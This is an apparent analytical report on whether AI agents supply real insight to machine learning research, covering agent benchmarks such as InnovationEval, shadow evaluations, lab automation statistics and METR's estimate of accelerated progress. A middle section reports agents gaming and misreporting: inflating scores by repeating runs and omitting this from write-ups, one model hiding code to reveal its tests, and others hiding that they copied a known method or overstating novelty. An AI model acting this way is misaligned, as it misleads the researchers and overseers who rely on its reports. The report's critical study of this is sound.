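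Losing variety may have mattered less in the August study. On the ten problems, the agents' scores kept rising as their methods became more alike, and the teams with the widest range of ideas did not do better. These problems already had well-known remedies that the agents mostly had to adapt. Teaching a strong model from a weak one had no such remedy, as the 0.23 from four tuned methods suggests, so searching widely mattered more. The August agents were also newer and started with a survey, and neither study shows which of these differences explains the result.

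It is also unclear whether a researcher needed to write the April directions. A program could have drawn nine families of methods at random from a textbook and given one to each agent. If this would have worked equally well, the agents benefited from being kept apart, not from human judgement about which directions were promising. Claude's own list of specific ideas did badly, but it lacked variety, so that result does not answer the question.

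### What the agents' papers offer a reader

The August agents wrote a short paper for each of their 1,601 methods. In each paper, the agent explains its reasoning, cites at least five earlier works, and gives the training objective, data and settings. It has to finish the paper before training begins, so it cannot invent an explanation to fit the result. AutoML-Zero's best program came with no such explanation. Together with the scores, the papers record hundreds of failures that human researchers would rarely publish.

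The winning paper on deception contains an idea that a person could reuse. Training a model to resist false statements may teach it to contradict everything. The agent therefore used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it could succeed only by checking whether the statement was true. The paper calls this "truth-conditional continuation routing" and combines it with several other techniques, which makes the useful part harder to find.

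A paper written in advance also cannot show which part of a method worked, so people had to run further experiments to find out. On the problem of users' mistaken beliefs, they first limited the agents to ordinary training on example answers, and the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. They then also let the agents train the model to match the full set of probabilities produced by a copy of itself that had not seen the user's opinion. This raised the best result to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% when the agents could use anything. Freedom to choose the data had made little difference. For someone working on this problem, knowing to start with the training objective may be more useful than the winning method, though this lesson comes from single runs on one small model.

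Nobody tested whether reading the agents' papers makes a researcher better. The 28 participants could have read the papers on one problem and then proposed methods for another, with a comparison group reading ordinary research for the same time. Human ideas added almost nothing to the agents' results, but without such a test, it is unknown how much insight the agents give people.

Other language models rated the agents' ideas about as original as the human ones. On a scale from 1 to 100, the winning methods on users' beliefs and power seeking scored 39 and 42 for novelty, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Chen and colleagues then ran the agents again on both problems and let them train only methods that a Claude judge found surprising. The winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, and their benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the invented conversations, the new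 method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for users' beliefs was only slightly better than no training at all. The agents can evidently move away from the standard literature when forced to, but two problems are too few to show whether doing so usually helps.

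## Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a training method

Anthropic's August agents started from a survey of published research and relied on it heavily. The research group Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether agents could invent a method they had never read about. The test takes a training method from a recent paper by human researchers, gives agents the same problem without the paper, and measures how much of the method's improvement they achieve.

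*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, published in October. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the target paper. Each agent had to invent a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Post-training is the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with the ideas, write the code, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

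### The method the agents had to match

The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It improves on the usual way of training language models to solve problems with checkable answers. In the usual approach, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and a program marks each one, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GRPO, the standard method in the paper's comparisons, then gives answer i the credit

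Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average mark in the group),

where rᵢ is the answer's mark. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25. Every token, or piece of text, in the passing answers gets a credit of 0.75 and becomes more likely, and every token in the failing answers gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. A program with a single wrong character therefore gets the same negative credit from beginning to end. If all eight answers fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

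But a failed program usually produces an error message, which contains far more information than a zero. SDPO uses it as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question x.
2. A program tests the answers and returns feedback f, such as an error message or a list of failed tests. If another answer in the group passed, SDPO adds it to the feedback as an example.
3. The same model receives the question again, now with the feedback, and goes through its original answer token by token. It does not write a new answer. At each position, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
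4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, which it gives without feedback, towards these better-informed ones.

Hübotter and colleagues call the model with feedback the self-teacher and the model without it the student. The quantity that training reduces is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( p_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ).

Here y₁…yₜ₋₁ is the part of the answer before position t, and p_θ is the model's probabilities for the next token. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are the same. Training holds the teacher's side fixed, since otherwise the model could also reduce L by learning to ignore the feedback.

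As a result, every possible token gets its own credit:

credit = log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

In an example from the paper, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range ending at n + 1, which in Python includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student gave the "+ 1" a probability of 90% and the teacher gives it 10%. The "+ 1" then gets a credit of log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. The function's name gets a credit near zero, because the feedback barely changes the probability the teacher gives it.

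Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming-contest problems with an eight-billion-parameter model. The model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and a tool-use task, where the only feedback was other successful answers, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. But SDPO did worse than GRPO on the biology questions and helped small models very little, probably because they are worse at using feedback.

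They also tested why the method works. When they averaged the credit over each whole answer, SDPO still beat GRPO, so the feedback is useful even without identifying which token was wrong. Giving each token separate credit improved the result further.

Other researchers have already built on the idea. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that methods of this type can settle on a suboptimal solution, and proposes a modified version called DistIL. SDPO therefore gave people an insight as well as a better score, whereas the agents in InnovationEval only had to match a score.

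### How much of the human gain the agents achieved

Epoch expresses each result as a share of the human gain:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

SDPO's gain on the programming problems above was 7.6 points, so on that scale a share of 15% would be 1.1 points.

Of the two models, only GPT-5.6 Sol made a real improvement. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's share was 35%. But its method made training much slower, and the share fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared similar training times and excluded gains that did not come from the method itself. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

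Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch's test, the underlying model may have been capable of more than Fable 5's result suggests. A lack of computing power was probably not the main obstacle for either model. One of Hübotter and colleagues' runs on science questions took four processors about six hours, so 3,000 processor-hours would be enough for roughly 125 runs of that size.

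### Write-ups that overstated the results

Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results. As a made-up example, suppose luck typically moves a score up or down by one point. The best of ten identical runs would then be about 1.5 points too high on average, a fifth of SDPO's gain on the programming problems.

The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In its write-up, it mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the scores. Sol did not mention them at all in its own. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. In separate tests, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by Sol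 than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass.

Although the new methods did very little, the write-ups also described them in detail and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. This matters more for insight than for the score. A person can use a better model without knowing why it is better, but someone who reads the explanation and builds the same mechanism into another system will waste their time. By the measure used in this report, such a write-up could even give negative insight, if its readers do worse than they would have without it. Unlike Anthropic's August study, InnovationEval did not require agents to write their papers before training, and Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

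### Knowing the method and carrying it out

OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models before Epoch finished its write-up, and the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. With these models, the test could measure whether an agent that already had the idea could make it work, but no longer whether an agent could invent it.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not say so in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. It presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of the three matched the paper's result, and Owen and Bye conclude that agents still struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out.

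The SDPO paper shows how easily someone could have the right idea and reject it. The simplest version, in which the teacher is always the latest copy of the student, scored only 36.1% on the programming problems, worse than GRPO, and its training eventually broke down. When the teacher was a slowly changing average of recent students, the score was 49.3%. Error messages alone, the most obvious kind of feedback, gave 39.9% in a shorter run, compared with 48.3% when the feedback also included successful answers.

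An agent could therefore think of SDPO, test the simplest version, see it score below the baseline and move on. This may have happened to Fable 5.1. The low scores of Sol and Fable 5 do not prove that they lacked good ideas, because the final score reflects only the ideas that survived their own testing. Epoch could check by having researchers search the agents' records for promising ideas they dropped and develop those ideas properly.

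Two other projects separate ideas from their execution. *InnoGym* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's novelty and its improvement separately on 18 tasks, and found that some agents produced novel approaches that were too fragile to improve the results much. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a new idea by giving agents a published paper with one results figure hidden, and an hour to reproduce that figure. This is still hard, because a paper leaves out many of the decisions behind its experiments.

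Falck and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to make those decisions while a coding agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote the code. On 60% of tasks based on papers from scientific fields outside its training, Faraday did better than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 working alone. GPT-5.5 could also write the code when it worked alone, so Faraday's advantage over it probably came from better choices about what to run. Another language model scored the results, although human experts mostly agreed with its scores where they checked. If the result holds up, developers may be able to train the skill of carrying out an idea without waiting for a larger model.

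### The limits of one target paper

InnovationEval compares agents with a human project that succeeded. Many research projects fail, and most failures go unpublished. If Epoch had given ten human teams the same baseline and 3,000 processor-hours, some of them might also have finished with 15% of the gain or less. Without that comparison, the result shows that the agents fell well short of a good paper, but not whether they did worse than a typical researcher would.

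SDPO may also be an unusually easy or hard idea to find. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), which appeared the month after SDPO, describes a closely related method in which a model learns from its own answers after a critique. Since separate groups arrived at similar ideas so close together, the ingredients were probably already in the literature, which makes the agents' failure to combine them stronger evidence of a limit in their ability. But the human researchers could read the latest papers and talk to colleagues, while Epoch's agents could do neither.

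More target papers would help with both problems. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) tested older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4. According to Wu's slides, the benchmark has 20 tasks from 14 papers and hides the original solutions from the agents. The models did fairly well on tasks that were mostly coding, but struggled with delicate changes to algorithms, stopped too early and managed their computing resources badly. However, a test built on published papers goes out of date once new models train on them, as Epoch found with GPT-6 Astra.

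### Two research questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using papers that were not yet public. They asked the researchers behind two conference submissions to write down a central question from their work, gave each question to an agent, and had the same researchers review the agent's paper. They call this a shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables, has learned from.

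The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. They had $3,000 for model fees, separate credit for experiments and full internet access. They did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computing environments. They also reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

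The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They had liked the agents' early hypotheses, which resembled their own first approaches, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after small, weak experiments. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly using artificial changes to the data. It had about 110 hours left to start again, but it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

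The agent had already received this criticism from a separate copy of the model, which reviewed its drafts and pointed out that six failed measurements do not establish that nothing will work. Neither agent's reviewer ever recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Carrying out an idea therefore involves both getting experiments to run, which the agents did very well, and deciding which experiment would settle a question and when to go back to an earlier idea, which they did poorly.

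Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent found a real dataset that had changed over time, which was an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper. It reported a negative result honestly, whereas the same model inflated its score in Epoch's test. The difference may be that Epoch gave it a number to beat, while a paper with a negative result still counted as finished work. One run of each kind is not enough to be sure.

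A shadow evaluation comes closer than InnovationEval to measuring insight, because the reviewers can say whether they learned anything about a question they had studied for months. They learned a little. For example, training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, and the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. One reviewer considered this finding potentially interesting, but nobody tested whether it improved the reviewers' later work.

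The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists in other fields rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and favoured ideas similar to their own. This bias probably did not decide the outcome here, since the reviewers liked the agents' ideas and objected to the data and reasoning, and the automated reviews raised many of the same objections.

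Two papers are a very small sample, and some of the researchers who led the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They acknowledge this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* and plan to repeat the test regularly, perhaps with a team that includes people who disagree with them.

### The AI Scientist and peer review

An earlier system, The AI Scientist, had already passed a more familiar test, peer review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes how the system chooses an idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the code, analyses the results, writes the paper and reviews it. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* says people gave it only a broad topic. With the organisers' permission, the company submitted three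 of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2025.

Reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6. According to Sakana AI, the average of 6.33 was above the usual acceptance threshold and higher than the scores of 55% of the human papers. The company then withdrew the paper, as it had agreed to do beforehand. The paper reported that a particular way of training neural networks did not help them combine familiar parts in new ways. An editorial from *Nature*, reprinted by The Point, calls this finding "unusually underwhelming" and says the journal was interested in how the work was done.

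The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If it had accepted papers at random at that rate, at least one of three would have passed 97% of the time, and about two would have passed on average. One success in three is therefore weak evidence that the system does good research. Peer review is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which the conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

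Agents' work is particularly hard to review from the paper alone, because reviewers can't tell whether the experiments support the paper's claims. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer, can't be trusted on its own, and that reviews that also cover the underlying files reveal further failures. In the shadow evaluations, the same reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

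| Test | Who or what judges the work | What a good result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | A score on one task, and researchers who check the method | The agent found a method that works | Whether the method works elsewhere and whether the explanation is right |
| Shadow evaluation | Researchers who have spent months on the question | Experts found the answer convincing | Whether reading it helps anyone with new problems |
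| Blind peer review | Reviewers with a few hours per paper | The paper is of the standard people publish | Whether the finding is correct or useful |

Epoch could extend its test to measure insight. A second agent would read the first agent's write-up and try to improve a different model, and Epoch would compare its result with that of an agent that had not read the write-up. An honest write-up of a modest method might then score higher than a misleading write-up of a better one.

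### Newer models and the choice of question

No second round of InnovationEval or of the shadow evaluations appears to have come out by early December 2026, so nobody has reported how the newest models do on a method they have never seen. Epoch did test them on its own everyday work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of these models, nor any of four others, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The tasks did not require inventing anything, so the results are only weak evidence about whether the models could find something like SDPO.

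In both InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations, people chose the question. In November 2026, the group Free Systems tested that choice separately, in political economy. It compared language models with the published research of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. Yang Liang (2026) reports for the Chinese news site DoNews that GPT-6.2 Astra's study designs won 93% of blind comparisons with Snyder's. But in choosing questions worth studying, every OpenAI model won less than half of its comparisons, and only Claude Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder.

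## Automated research inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that build the strongest language models also use them every day to develop the next ones. This gives agents many more chances to contribute an idea than a benchmark with one target paper does. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much of this work agents do, and both wrote that people still decide what to work on.

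### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Since the definition leaves the direction to people, a system could meet it without proposing a line of research. OpenAI relied on its own measurements and did not name a test that the system had to pass.

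OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and need less supervision. That would automate problem formulation, the stage that Khuat and colleagues expected to need people longest. OpenAI itself describes a researcher that works under human supervision, and does not promise that the system will choose the questions.

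By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this average is equivalent to four agents running for 6.2 hours each during one researcher's eight-hour day. Until June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the total human working time.

Kahn reports the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but it measures running time, which is an input. An agent that spends a day on failed experiments adds as much to the total as one that finds an improvement. The figure is also an average, and use varied widely between people. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build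 infrastructure.

### What OpenAI's agents do all day

OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

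This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI measured output in tokens. A program can take thousands of tokens, while a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence. Agents could be making many decisions even if planning is a tiny share of their output.

The figures on human intervention are more useful. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. A language model judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the unclear cases. The company does not sort the interventions by kind, so restarting a crashed job counts the same as suggesting a better experiment.

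Agents also now give researchers some of the help they used to get from colleagues. Researchers post fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours because so few people came. Some researchers presumably learn from the agent why their experiment broke, while others may just accept the fix.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power by then. OpenAI expects the overall speedup in research to be smaller than these figures, because people will spend more and more of their time on the tasks that agents do worst. According to the company, people still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

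### Anthropic's code and who sets the goals

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure counts lines that went into production and probably understates Claude's share, because Anthropic's tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

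The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 members of its research teams was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower, low-confidence estimate that AI help was worth about as much as having staff work 1.55 times as fast.

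Anthropic says that in engineering, people can now give Claude a goal without supplying the method, and that in research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In one test, each new model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude therefore supplies many small ideas about how to reach a goal. According to Anthropic, people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

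Anthropic also tested some of this judgement directly. It found 129 moments in old working sessions when a researcher was about to take a detour. It showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

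The person had chosen badly at those moments, and so was easier to beat. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. The overall figure depends on how often researchers choose badly. If they did so in one decision out of ten, Claude's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time, and if they did so in half, about 42%. Even the lower figure could be valuable if researchers could tell which suggestions to accept, but the test used old sessions, so nobody acted on any of them.

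Anthropic argues that the remaining gap may not slow progress much, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good argument about pace, but it is less helpful on insight, because somebody still has to think of each small improvement, and Anthropic does not report how often Claude does. The company also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue, which makes choosing among them more important.

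### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

METR, the organisation that found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in its tests, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

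Part of the estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it is.

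METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The interviews suggest how AI could have done so. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports one researcher's account that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them.

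But the 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR itself thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025.

The available figures for Anthropic get smaller as they get closer to the progress of the models themselves:

| Measure | Period | Increase |
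|---|---|---|
| Staff polls on how much faster an internal model made their own work | October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 times |
| Staff survey on output with and without AI | March 2026 | About 4 times |
| Rate at which the models improved | October 2026 | About 2 times |

The rows cover different months and models, so they are not strictly comparable. The polls were also informal, with staff voting by emoji on Slack. Still, the drop from 12 to 2 is what one would expect if agents speed up some parts of research but leave people waiting for the others.

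METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. This finding bears more directly on insight than the doubled pace does, but the public version gives no examples that outsiders could check.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

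METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods have become) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

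Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If Anthropic is right, the withheld evidence contains what this report calls insight, meaning knowledge that would help another company on new problems. Outsiders cannot tell whether people or agents produced that knowledge.

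### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2x and called a figure above 2x plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of its indicators.

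METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, interpreting the assessment and the policy to mean that Anthropic had crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

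On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether a company observes the speed-up or expects it, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The announcement therefore adds little evidence about what Claude contributes now, though acting on a forecast makes sense for a safety rule, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late. A lab could also meet the threshold with people coming up with every idea.

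### What a lab would have to record

Two hypothetical labs each used to adopt ten improvements to their training method a year and now adopt 20. In the first lab, researchers think of all 20 and agents write the code. In the second, researchers think of ten and agents think of the other ten. Both labs could report the same agent-hours, the same share of code written by agents and the same doubled pace, even though agents supplied ideas only in the second.

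Code output can grow without research growing in proportion. Readers discussing a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considered a case where coding takes half of a researcher's time and every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Instant coding would then only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. An eightfold increase would require coding to have taken seven-eighths of the day before. Otherwise, engineers must now be writing more code for each hour of other work, and Anthropic does mention tools and clean-up jobs that nobody would have got round to before. One commenter, writing about product development, found that easier coding let a team test more ideas but that good ones turned up about as often as before.

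Labour can still lead to insight indirectly. If agents run ten times as many experiments, people may learn something from the results, as they did from the millions of models behind TabArena. To find out how much comes from the agents themselves, a lab would need to keep a record for each change it adopts:

- who first proposed it, with the original wording
- what the agent had read, and what people had told it, before it made the proposal
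- how many other proposals people and agents made that the lab rejected
- how much worse the final model becomes without the change
- whether anyone later used the same idea on a different problem

METR did part of this on a small scale in April 2026, when it classified human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest from which Karpathy's agent borrowed ideas. Inside a company, the first item on the list would often be hard to fill in. If a researcher asks for ten ideas and picks the fourth, the agent proposed it but the person recognised that it was good. The lab should record both steps as they happen, because people will later remember who thought of what in their own favour.

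A lab could also run an experiment in which the agents on a randomly chosen half of its projects may write code but not suggest directions, then compare how many improvements each half produces with the same computing budget. That would slow down a company racing its competitors. Sorting the interventions that OpenAI already counts would be much less disruptive, and would at least show how often the person supplied an idea and how often they only restarted a job.

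## Why machine learning is harder to automate than chess

Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic has published shows that agents supply most of the ideas in machine learning research. One reason to expect that they eventually will is that something similar has already happened in chess. Khuat and colleagues raised the comparison only as a question, but anyone who wanted to argue from it would need premises like these:

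1. Chess programs overtook people, and then began to teach them, through search and learning, with little human knowledge of the game.
2. This worked because a program could score its own attempts cheaply and reliably, as often as it liked.
3. A program that designs machine learning systems can score its attempts in the same way.
4. What such a program learns on one task will help it with others.
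5. If search and learning can beat people at a game, they can also beat people at designing programs that learn.

If all five are true, automated machine learning should eventually give more insight than it receives. The history of chess supports the first two fairly well, so the argument depends on how closely machine learning resembles chess.

### Sutton's case for search and learning

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the lesson of chess applies to AI in general. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which always helps at first but later stops helping and even gets in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, which keep improving as computing gets cheaper. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, for example,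 entries that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that needed far more computation.

Chess fits the pattern less well than the essay implies. Sutton credits Deep Blue's victory to massive search, but its team spent most of the time before the rematch writing chess knowledge by hand. AlphaZero is a much better example. Auto-sklearn's results also fit the first half of the pattern, since advice from past work helped most when time was short.

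Sutton has since become more cautious about the lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it an observation about one period of 70 years, which need not hold for the next 70. He also said that large language models use massive computation but also a lot of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. In July 2026, he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

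Sutton's views therefore give reason to doubt that today's research agents will repeat AlphaZero's success. Those agents run on language models trained on human writing, so by his reasoning they should reach a limit. Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point and then learn from experience. Sutton answered that this was possible in principle, but that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. He thought this was because people become locked into that approach, though he admitted he was speculating.

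Patel's reply is somewhat persuasive for research agents, because an agent that runs an experiment finds out whether its idea worked. But the agent may not learn from the result. Amazon's agent kept repeating a failed experiment despite a written warning, which a system that learned from experience should not do.

### Choosing what counts as winning

The rules of chess determine who has won, and AlphaZero could apply them to every game it played. In machine learning, someone has to choose what the system should optimise, and the best design can depend on that choice.

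Suppose a hospital wants to screen 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill. Model A misses 30 of the ill patients and raises 10 false alarms. Model B misses only 5 but raises 95 false alarms. A makes 40 errors and B makes 100, so a search for the highest accuracy would choose A. But if missing an ill patient is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors count as 610 and B's as 195, so B is much better. B is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and more searching cannot determine whether the right ratio is 2 or 20.

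The acceptable error rate also depends on the application. Khuat and colleagues point out that people may put up with disliking 40% of the music a program recommends, but would be appalled if 20% of the convictions a program recommended were wrong.

Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) add in *A Call to Action for a Human-Centered AutoML Paradigm* that users often don't know all their requirements in advance. For instance, a bank may need a model it can explain to a regulator, and such qualities are hard to put into a single score before anyone has seen a result.

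One solution is to show users pairs of results, ask which they prefer, and infer a score from their answers, so they never have to write a formula. Another is to search for several models with different trade-offs and let someone choose among them. Both methods make it easier to define a goal, but the preferences still come from people.

Automated machine learning and AlphaZero both depend on people to set a goal. People had to decide only once that AlphaZero should play chess, whereas many machine learning applications need a new decision. Research on language models is closer to chess, because researchers can use the same measure, how well a model predicts unseen text, to score thousands of experiments. This may be one reason agents have made progress there.

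### The price of a trial

AlphaZero could learn from 44 million training games because each one took very little computation, an average of 3.7 processor-seconds. Silver and colleagues report that it spent about 40 milliseconds on each move during training.

| Trial | Processor time | Self-play games in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| One AlphaZero game | 3.7 seconds | 1 |
| One method in Anthropic's August study | 30 minutes | About 490 |
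| One network in Zoph and Le's first search | 42 hours | About 41,000 |
| The largest model in OpenRSI's optimiser task | 2,900 hours | About 2.8 million |

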